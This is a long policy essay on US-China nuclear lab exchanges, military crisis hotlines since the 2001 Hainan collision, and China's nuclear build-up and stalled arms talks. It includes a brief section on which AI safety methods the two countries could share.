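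In October 1998 the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Three years earlier, an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead carried on American submarines, and some information about six other warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles. It also criticised the laboratory exchanges. Di Capua, a Livermore scientist, quotes the committee's allegation that the Chinese weapons academy had "pursued a very close relationship" with the American laboratories.

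Hecker stresses that the atmosphere was partisan and that Republicans wanted to blame Clinton's policy of engagement. But the committee, including its Democrats, approved the report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee finished the classified version in January 1999 and published a censored one in May.

By then the accusations were front-page news. In March the Energy Department had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who defends the exchanges, still thinks Lee committed "egregious" security violations.

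The most detailed criticism came from a Stanford University study of the Cox Report, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which found factual errors and some conclusions that the evidence did not support. Readers of the Cox Report could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from published sources. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky objected that the committee had counted the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits. These critics had interests of their own. Panofsky had promoted exchanges with China since the 1970s, and Di Capua, a co-author of the Stanford study, worked at one of the laboratories under suspicion.

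A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the head of US intelligence, reached a more balanced verdict. It found that China had obtained secret warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible benefits for safety.

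Nobody has shown that the leak came from the exchanges. The joint projects are an unlikely source because the informant appeared in 1995, a year before the first workshops. The less formal visits began in the late 1970s, so their timing does not rule them out. The scandal nevertheless ended the exchanges. China broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, and US agencies and members of Congress discouraged US scientists from renewing it.

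### When safety can be separated from design

Washington had been more willing to share nuclear safety information with the Soviet Union than with China. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of them. The Soviet Union could then design its own locks without either country showing the other a warhead.

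France, an ally, received much more. The Nixon administration approved cooperation on nuclear safety in 1971, and American experts later advised on the weapons themselves through what they called negative guidance. Richard Ullman revealed in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the wrong track.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines transfers of nuclear safety technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that countries can share safety know-how more easily when they can separate it from weapon design. A simple method can spread as a general idea, but a complex one often requires engineers to work together closely because much of what they know is hard to write down. That contact can expose secrets.

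How much each safety measure reveals about warhead design explains much of what the two countries did. A guard can protect plutonium without knowing how a warhead works, so materials accounting was fairly easy to share. One-point safety depends on the arrangement of the explosives and the nuclear core, so explaining how to achieve it would reveal the design itself. Permissive action links (PALs) fall between the two. The idea of a coded lock reveals little, but advice on building one that a skilled thief cannot bypass requires knowledge of the warhead's electronics.

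China's own tests show how closely safety and capability can be connected. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. They did use a test in July 1996 to demonstrate insensitive explosives. But according to a 2025 history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, the test they carried out during the October 1994 visit proved principles for more advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. American help with the safety work might also have helped China develop those warheads.

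A rival can learn something useful even from exchanges on harmless subjects. Hecker now believes that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories organised research than in specific secrets. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with large experimental facilities, supercomputers and its own graduate school. Hecker still considers the exchanges worthwhile because they gave the United States a rare view of China's weapons complex. Refusing to cooperate also did not isolate China, whose weapons scientists had been working with Russian ones since the early 1990s and continued to do so after the American exchanges ended. That work was mostly on weapons-related science and much less on safety.

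### What the two countries rebuilt

Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the US government to state in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, partly because the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose own relatives had begun to think of them as thieves. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) described the subject as still sensitive.

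Civilian cooperation recovered much better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, with laboratories and courses on protecting nuclear material. It opened in March 2016. Stanford researchers also ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts, including some from the weapons academy. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) lists security against nuclear terrorism among the main topics.

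The centre still operates, but official US-China work on nuclear security has stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, blames strategic competition. NTI and two Chinese partners held a track 2 meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026, part of a series that began in 2018.

There is some evidence that the exchanges made a catastrophe less likely, but it is thin. Hecker, who has visited China about 40 times, saw security at civilian sites improve dramatically, although China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency also contributed. He is less consistent about the military sites, where a theft would matter most. He says in one place that he is unsure how much the weapons complex adopted, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at every Chinese nuclear site. Outsiders cannot check, because the United States lost its direct contact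 with the weapons complex in 1999.

### Sharing AI safety methods

Ding's argument suggests that exchanges on AI should start with knowledge that reveals little about how to build a powerful system. Procedures for reporting accidents or for testing a model before its release are reasonable candidates. Advice on protecting a model from theft is the nearest equivalent to a PAL. The United States would be safer if terrorists could not steal a dangerous Chinese model, although better security would also keep out American spies.

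Other methods are harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from alignment research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Even a test can be sensitive if its questions show which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons because companies and universities publish much of their safety research, so Chinese scientists can already read it without any agreement between governments. Official exchanges would add the most where developers keep their methods secret, but the two governments would also find it hardest to separate safety from capability there.

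## Military crisis communication since the 2001 aircraft collision

When American and Chinese forces have an accident, each government needs to find out quickly what happened and what the other intends to do. If either mistook a pilot's error for an attack, the two countries could stumble into war. The two militaries have set up several crisis communication channels since 1998, but China has often declined to use them when a crisis occurred.

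### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese naval fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller aircraft that collects electronic signals, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed into the sea and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell at least 5,000 feet before its crew of 24 regained control. They landed at a military airfield on Hainan 26 minutes after the collision, and Chinese troops detained them.

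Beijing said that the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the Chinese fighter. American officials replied that the EP-3 had been flying straight on autopilot, and showed a video from January in which the same fighter came within 20 feet of a US aircraft. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says that the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, had already made two close approaches that morning. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concludes that he was apparently trying to impress or intimidate the crew and misjudged a close pass. Washington had formally protested to Beijing about such flying in December 2000.

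The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, asked for a meeting as soon as he heard about the collision. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, describes what followed in an oral history, ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). It was a Sunday, and Prueher could find no one at the foreign ministry or among the senior leaders. Johnson heard later that most of them, including President Jiang Zemin, had been out planting trees for Arbor Day. Chinese diplomats received Prueher at seven in the evening, about ten hours after the collision. By then Washington had decided to issue a public statement, which offended Beijing, where officials thought the matter should have gone to a much higher level first.

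Even after American officials reached the foreign ministry, which promised them access to the crew, officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on 3 April. Jiang left for Latin America the next day without delegating the decision to anyone, and the talks nearly stopped. Vice-Premier Qian Qichen, who was travelling with him, was "not available" for a call from the US secretary of state, Colin Powell. Powell sent a letter through the Chinese ambassador instead, and the Congressional Research Service identifies that letter as the apparent turning point.

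The United States wanted its crew and its $80 million aircraft back, and the right to keep flying near China. China wanted an apology and an end to the flights. They also disagreed about the law. A coastal state has special economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, and China claims it can also forbid foreign military activity there. The United States recognises no such power beyond the 12-nautical-mile territorial sea. Both countries had economic reasons to settle, since China was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and American firms had business in China.

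In his letter of 11 April, Prueher wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and "very sorry" that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, but he did not apologise for the flight. The crew left the next day. A Russian cargo plane flew the aircraft out in pieces, the last of them in July. China billed the United States about $1 million and rejected the Pentagon's offer of $34,567.

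### What the agreements require

At the time of the collision, the two militaries already had an agreement on safety at sea and in the air, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998. *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), the full text in "The World and Japan" Database, provides for an annual meeting of two or three days led by an admiral or general from each side, with working groups and, if both sides agree, special meetings. Both sides must agree on the agenda. A party that cannot take part must say so in writing, and either can leave the agreement with three months' notice. The agreement sets no rules for pilots or captains and does not establish a hotline.

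After the collision, the Pentagon suggested that the agreement might provide a basis for discussing the accident. China refused and had its foreign ministry lead the talks, so the two countries settled the incident without using the only military channel designed for accidents.

In 2008 the two governments agreed to a defence telephone link, a secure line between the Pentagon and the Ministry of National Defence in Beijing. Officials arrange calls on the link in advance, and either side can decline. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that American calls on such lines had rung for hours in an empty room.

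Two memoranda of understanding followed in 2014. Under one, each military agrees to notify the other of major activities, such as new defence strategies, and to invite observers to some exercises. A 2015 annex covers the use of the telephone link in a crisis. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters. Ships should communicate early, keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or weapons radar at each other. A 2015 annex for aircraft asks pilots to keep a safe separation and avoid rude gestures. It gives no minimum distance, so a pilot can always claim that a close pass was safe. Both memoranda are voluntary and not binding under international law. Officers review compliance with the encounter rules once a year, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

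American officers often compare these arrangements with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their fleets. Washington proposed the talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement was binding. It required ships to stay well clear of each other and aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution near the other side's forces, and it banned simulated attacks. The two navies met every year to review incidents, and kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

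The 2014 encounter rules are similar to the US-Soviet rules, so the wording probably explains little of the difference in results. The Soviet navy operated worldwide, and Soviet and American ships shadowed each other equally often. Both navies therefore needed protection from the other's recklessness, and both wanted the freedom to operate near foreign coasts. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China. Rules that make those encounters safer let the United States keep operating there, but China would prefer that it stop.

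### Contact as a concession

Both governments have broken off military contact to express anger. The United States did so after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. China did so after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

The most serious break of recent years began in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the air and sea safety meetings held under the 1998 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that Beijing suspended the hotline. China cancelled the safety meetings in the same month that it held large exercises around Taiwan, when an accident was more likely than usual. The two defence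 ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, after it drifted across the United States for several days. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Immediately after the shootdown, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a dialogue, though the Pentagon wants the line most when relations are tense. Diplomats again kept talking, and the American and Chinese foreign policy chiefs met in Munich two weeks later.

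Other disputes also disrupted military contacts. In June 2023 China turned down a meeting between Austin and its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. China removed Li that October, and in November Xi and President Biden agreed to restore military contacts. Calls and meetings resumed over the following months, although UA.News describes use of the hotline as limited. China soon went back to tying talks to other disputes. It suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024, and in November its new defence minister, Dong Jun, refused to meet Austin in Laos. Beijing blamed arms sales to Taiwan for both decisions.

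### Do channels encourage risk?

The American case for keeping the lines open is that the two countries' ships and aircraft will meet regardless of political relations, and a quick explanation can stop an accident from looking like an attack. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said, in remarks published in Russian in Mail.ru's *Пентагон*, that open lines help the two militaries settle clashes and reduce miscalculation, and that talking does not mean surrender by either side.

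Chinese officers object that the main danger comes from American forces operating so close to China. *Reflection on the 20th Anniversary of the EP-3 Incident* (Hu and Li, 2021), written for a Chinese think tank, describes the EP-3's mission as "close-in reconnaissance on China". On this view, a channel that makes such missions safer will lead the United States to fly more of them. People who have negotiated with the Chinese military compare the argument to an objection to giving speeding drivers seat belts. In Singapore in 2023, Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

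This is the same risk compensation described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and the worry has some basis. The United States wants to keep flying, and in 2001 officials listed the right to do so as their first priority after the crew came home. A government that wants foreign aircraft to keep their distance may also benefit if the pilots of those aircraft fear a collision.

If crisis channels encouraged American flights, flights should fall when the channels close, but there is little sign of that. The US military resumed reconnaissance off China on 7 May 2001, while China still held the EP-3 and before the two sides had agreed on any new safety measures. It also kept flying throughout the suspension of channels in 2022 and 2023. Washington may have flown partly to show that China could not intimidate it, in which case closing a channel would not deter it. Channels could still encourage flights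 in the long run, but nobody has measured that effect.

China's position is also less absolute than the objection suggests. After safety talks in Hawaii in May 2026, its military said that good communication helps frontline troops behave more professionally and avoid miscalculation. The statement, reported in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), also condemned close-in reconnaissance.

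### Unsafe encounters and a reassuring call

The best-known figures on unsafe encounters come from the Pentagon, which said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The total was nearly 300 when intercepts of allied aircraft were included. The Pentagon decided what counted as risky, and China blames the flights themselves, but the videos and photographs released with the figures show some very close passes.

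The increase in risky intercepts began in autumn 2021, seven years after the two militaries had agreed on rules for encounters and almost a year before China cancelled the safety talks, so neither the rules nor the talks prevented it. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts of their aircraft after Xi and Biden met in November 2023. Chinese pilots seem to have responded more to the state of relations, or to orders that reflected it, than to the rules. Because the leaders improved relations and restored the channels at the same time, the figures cannot show how much the channels contributed to the decline.

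The strongest case for a military channel comes from October 2020, when General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that no American attack was coming. Milley later told Congress that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about one. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, and Li took both calls. Such calls are supposed to correct a false fear of attack, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how frightened it was or whether Milley's words changed anything.

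It was also easier for Li to answer than it was for Chinese officials in 2001 or 2023. China had lost no pilot or balloon, and Milley was offering reassurance. After an accident, a Chinese officer who takes a call may have to accept or reject the American account before China's leaders have settled on their own. In 2001 even the foreign ministry kept repeating its initial version when Prueher asked for details. If this is the main reason Chinese officials don't answer, the two sides could help by agreeing beforehand who will take the call and letting that person exchange facts without admitting fault. This would do little good when Beijing is refusing to talk as a protest.

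### The unfinished memorandum

The channels were busier in late 2026 than they had been for years. Hegseth and Dong had met in Malaysia in autumn 2025 and agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate". Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* pointed out that such channels had existed for years. Around the start of September 2026, the US commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang's command covers the Taiwan Strait, so he would probably direct Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan, the war both countries most need to avoid. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), it was the group's fourth meeting.

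The main new proposal is a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign it as soon as possible. The leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

This time Washington is moving more slowly than Beijing. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, says that China proposed the memorandum and is keen on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about its scope. In Shenzhen, Xi even made something like the usual American argument, calling for open channels and warning that mistrust can turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Beijing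 may have changed its mind about the value of crisis channels, or it may want the memorandum mainly as proof that relations are good. Whether it answers calls when relations are poor would help to show which.

The militaries were still working on the text of the new memorandum in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* noted in November that the two governments had not published its procedures or said who could activate the channels. Experts cited by Kommersant think the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions but are too low-level for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. Neither government has said whether the memorandum would keep the lines open during a dispute over Taiwan, the issue over which China has most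 often closed them.

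## China's nuclear build-up and the search for arms talks

A hotline can help two governments deal with an accident, but it does not change how many warheads they own or how fast they could fire them. For decades China had so few nuclear weapons that American and Soviet negotiators left it out of their treaties. It had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. The United States wants talks that lead to limits, but China has never accepted any limits. The risk is a nuclear war, which could start with a false alarm or grow out of fighting over Taiwan.

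### The three arsenals

Most public figures on China's nuclear forces come from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces and from a small team of researchers who estimate all the world's nuclear arsenals from satellite images, official statements and the amount of bomb material each country has probably made. The team's estimates for January 2026 are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The number of Chinese launchers comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

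| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Of these, on missiles or at operational bases | 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 0 | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 400 | 324 |

The Federation of American Scientists also puts China's stockpile at 620, but the same team produces both organisations' figures, so they are a single estimate. China's lead in launchers is less significant than it appears, because it has dug about 320 new silos in its northern deserts since 2020 but has probably built only about 150 warheads for them.

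The Pentagon's latest report, from December 2025, put China's warhead stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024. According to Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025), the Pentagon found that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon did not explain the slowdown. In a hawkish critique, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) complains that the Pentagon gave no estimate for 2025 and asks how a "massive" expansion can be consistent with slower production.

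The projection deserves some doubt. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, but it would have to add about 76 a year to pass 1,000 by the end of 2030. The Pentagon has also changed its forecasts. In 2020 it expected China's arsenal, then in the low 200s, to double in a decade, and a year later it raised the forecast to at least 1,000 by 2030. By 2024 the Pentagon had stopped repeating a projection of 1,500 by 2035, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* pointed out.

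The size of China's build-up depends largely on its supply of plutonium, which it has not produced in large quantities for weapons since the early 1990s. The Federation thinks China needs more plutonium to reach 1,000 warheads. Hui Zhang of Harvard, whose history of China's nuclear tests Hecker relied on, thinks the shortage matters less than people assume.

### Firing before the enemy's warheads land

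A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so the country under attack has at most that long to detect it, confirm the warning, decide and fire.

The Pentagon believes that China is building this capability. According to its 2025 report, Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and send an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars then check the detection, and China's leaders could order a counterstrike before the first explosion. The Pentagon also thinks that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. Erickson (2025) lists these details among the report's most significant disclosures.

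China used to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, and it probably still stores most of them that way. A missile can't be used for launch on warning unless its warhead is already mounted. Kristensen and Korda think China may now keep a few dozen warheads with its forces, some of them on submarines, but they call this estimate very uncertain. Nobody has published evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry nuclear warheads.

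The obvious danger is a false alarm. In November 1979, a training program on a US warning computer falsely indicated a massive Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to confirm that the alarm was false. Checking satellite data against radar data makes such a mistake less likely to end in a launch. Russia and the United States have accepted this risk for decades and together keep over 2,000 warheads on high alert.

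China says the new posture is compatible with its policy of no first use. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* explains that this policy dates from China's first nuclear test in 1964 and allows it to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. But if a warning of attack were false, a launch meant as retaliation would be the first nuclear strike of the war.

### Three explanations for the build-up

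*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese-language sources that China has always sized its arsenal against whichever country its leaders feared most. A 1965 plan provided for four missiles to target US bases in Asia, Soviet cities and the American mainland. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, China concentrated on the Soviet Union. In the 1980s its leaders decided they could hit enough Soviet cities and stopped building. Their force could barely reach the United States, which was then almost an ally.

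Zhang writes that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. On this account, China wants assured retaliation, a term that the earlier study *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* uses for deterring an enemy by threatening damage it would find unacceptable. In *Raising the Minimum*, Goldstein (2022) likewise thinks China is responding partly to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine and is not trying to have more warheads than the United States.

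China's account is similar. In November 2025 its government repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. That minimum rises whenever American weapons improve, so the promise sets no fixed limit on China's forces.

Another explanation is status. If Chinese leaders think the United States respects only strength, they may want a large arsenal so that Washington treats China as an equal and stops pressing it on other matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) says that Chinese leaders held back for decades because they had more important priorities and saw no immediate threat, and it connects the change to China's growing disputes with Western countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still has the limited aim of nuclear stability with the United States. Status alone doesn't explain the silos well, because China never announced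 them, and American researchers found them in satellite images in 2021. If China had only wanted to impress, it would probably have shown them off, as it did with new missiles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

American officials worry most about Taiwan. If China could threaten nuclear retaliation at every level, Washington might hesitate to defend the island. In 2024 the Pentagon linked the build-up to a Chinese aim to deter or defeat "third-party intervention in the Indo-Pacific" (Radio Free Asia, *China now has more than 600 nuclear warheads, Pentagon says*, 2024). Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, said before returning to a senior post there that China designed the build-up "to coerce unification of Taiwan if necessary" (South China Morning Post, *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*).

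The best evidence for this view is that China seems to be developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. China would not need such weapons to destroy cities in retaliation, but they would be useful for a limited strike on an airbase or a fleet. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Pentagon's judgement that these weapons would help China to "control nuclear escalation". Still, the Pentagon describes those strikes as counterstrikes, and the Chinese military proposed small nuclear weapons long ago to deter a Soviet invasion.

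The three motives can coexist. A force able to survive an American attack would also raise China's standing and make the United States more cautious over Taiwan, whatever Xi's reason for ordering it. The motive matters more for diplomacy, because American restraint on missile defence could slow the build-up if Zhang is right but would make little difference if Colby is.

### How a deterrent can fail

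An enemy can defeat a second-strike force by destroying the missiles before they launch or by shooting down the few that survive. New technology may help with both.

Conventionally armed missiles have become accurate enough to threaten some nuclear launchers. An American president might find a conventional strike easier to order than a nuclear one, so Chinese planners have to take it more seriously. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, would give China less warning of such a strike. They could also help China retaliate, because they are harder to intercept. China has more of them than any other country, though most carry conventional warheads.

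A conventional attack could also destroy nuclear weapons by mistake. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and reach the US base on Guam. The Bulletin assumes that about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. In a war over Taiwan, American aircraft might bomb DF-26 units to protect US ships, and Beijing could conclude that the United States was trying to destroy China's nuclear arsenal.

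Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. AI could make this harder by sorting quickly through satellite images, radar data and underwater sound. In November 2026 *The New York Times* reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many by military researchers who feared that American AI would help find and destroy China's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), a French summary, rightly adds that the studies are evidence of fear. They do not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden launchers.

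China's submarines are a weak alternative to its land-based missiles. Its six missile submarines can carry 72 long-range missiles in total, and the submarines due to replace them seem to be late. On 6 July 2026 one of the six apparently fired an older missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Fired from waters near China, that missile could reach Hawaii or Alaska but not the rest of the United States, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon believes that the submarines now carry a missile with a longer range.

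Missile defence can be used against missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to counter long-range missiles, and US officials have usually said their purpose is to stop a North Korean attack. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, and in May he put its cost at about $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. Trump's order also covers attacks by major powers, so Beijing can no longer assume that the shield is meant for other countries' missiles.

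An invented example shows how a first strike and a defence work together. Suppose China has 200 warheads that can reach the United States, an American first strike destroys 94 per cent of them, and the American defence can stop ten. Twelve warheads survive the strike and two get through. Without the first strike, the same defence would still stop only ten, and 190 would get through.

| Chinese warheads | Left to fire | Defence can stop | Get through |
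|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 600 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| 600 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 200, launched on warning | 200 | 10 | 190 |

If China triples its arsenal, 13 times as many warheads get through. The United States can cancel that gain by enlarging its defence, and China can then build more warheads, which is the security dilemma again. The last row shows why launching on warning is tempting. It saves far more warheads than building new ones does, and costs less, but it adds the risk of launching on a false alarm.

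The example is too simple because it assumes that a first strike always destroys the same share of the warheads. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 new silos, it would use 640 warheads, more than a third of the number it has deployed. It would have to attack every silo unless it knew which were empty, so even a half-filled silo field makes a first strike harder.

It is also debatable how many warheads must get through to deter an attack. Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. An American president who expected to lose two cities, and could not rule out losing 20, would have a strong reason not to attack. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, described above, also apply here. China may already be safer from attack than its planners think, but its planners may also fear that Washington will overrate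 its own defences and take more risks in a crisis.

### Would Washington ever strike first?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks this debate gives too much weight to technology. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he objects that analysts describe two nameless states with identical aims. In his view, the United States is content with the existing order and would use new weapons to protect it. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack China. China wants to change the order, above all over Taiwan, so he considers a Chinese advantage more dangerous. He thinks the likely route to nuclear war is a Chinese attack on a neighbour, followed by an American response and escalation.

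Kroenig also disputes the claim that a threatened government must "use or lose" its weapons. He argues that leaders in a crisis have other choices, all of them better than starting a nuclear war. He cites research that finds more wars between states of equal power than between unequal ones, and concludes that clear American superiority may be safer than parity. He recommends denying China advanced military technology and negotiating only agreements that preserve the present balance.

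His argument has some historical support. From the 1980s until recently, China could do little to retaliate against the United States, and the United States did not attack. But American superiority also gave China a reason to arm. Zhang traces China's 1955 decision to build the bomb to the nuclear threats it felt it had faced during the Korean War and the crises over Taiwan. A country may want a better deterrent simply to stop a stronger rival from threatening it, even if it does not expect a surprise attack.

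Kroenig's argument also assumes that American intentions are defensive and will stay that way, which China cannot verify. Chinese officers would be as unwilling to rely on that as American officers are to rely on China's no-first-use pledge. His warning about Taiwan is more persuasive, because a war there would probably start for political reasons. Technology would then affect whether the war stayed conventional, since a government that feared losing its missiles would have less time to think.

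### One meeting and a suspension

On 6 November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met in California, Chinese and American arms control officials gathered in Washington for their first formal talks on nuclear arms in almost five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its build-up and suggested practical steps to reduce risk. They said later that China had not given them a substantive answer.

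China suspended the talks on 17 July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, before a second meeting had taken place. A State Department spokesman complained that China was copying Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. China gave up very little by suspending the talks, because it had not wanted them much.

A few days later China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. The United States has long refused to make that promise because it wants allies such as Japan and South Korea to believe that it might use nuclear weapons to save them from defeat, and because it sees no way to verify such a pledge. Each proposal suited the side that made it, since openness would disadvantage China more, with its smaller force and greater reliance on secrecy,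 and no first use would take away an option the United States values near China's coast.

The most useful step came during the suspension, when China told the United States in advance about a missile test. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction. China may have wanted to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, or simply to look responsible while showing that the missile worked. Either way, the notice lowered the risk that someone would mistake the test for an attack, and China gave it without receiving any concession on Taiwan.

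There is no sign that the talks affected the build-up. Production slowed in 2024, the year China suspended the talks, so diplomacy probably did not cause the slowdown.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required them to exchange data. No treaty now limits the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. The United States has about 400 warheads in storage that would fit on its existing land-based missiles. Loading them would add more warheads to its deployed force than China has added to its whole stockpile since 2019.

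### What the three leaders promised

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met for about 70 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point declaration. The last point concerns nuclear weapons. According to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

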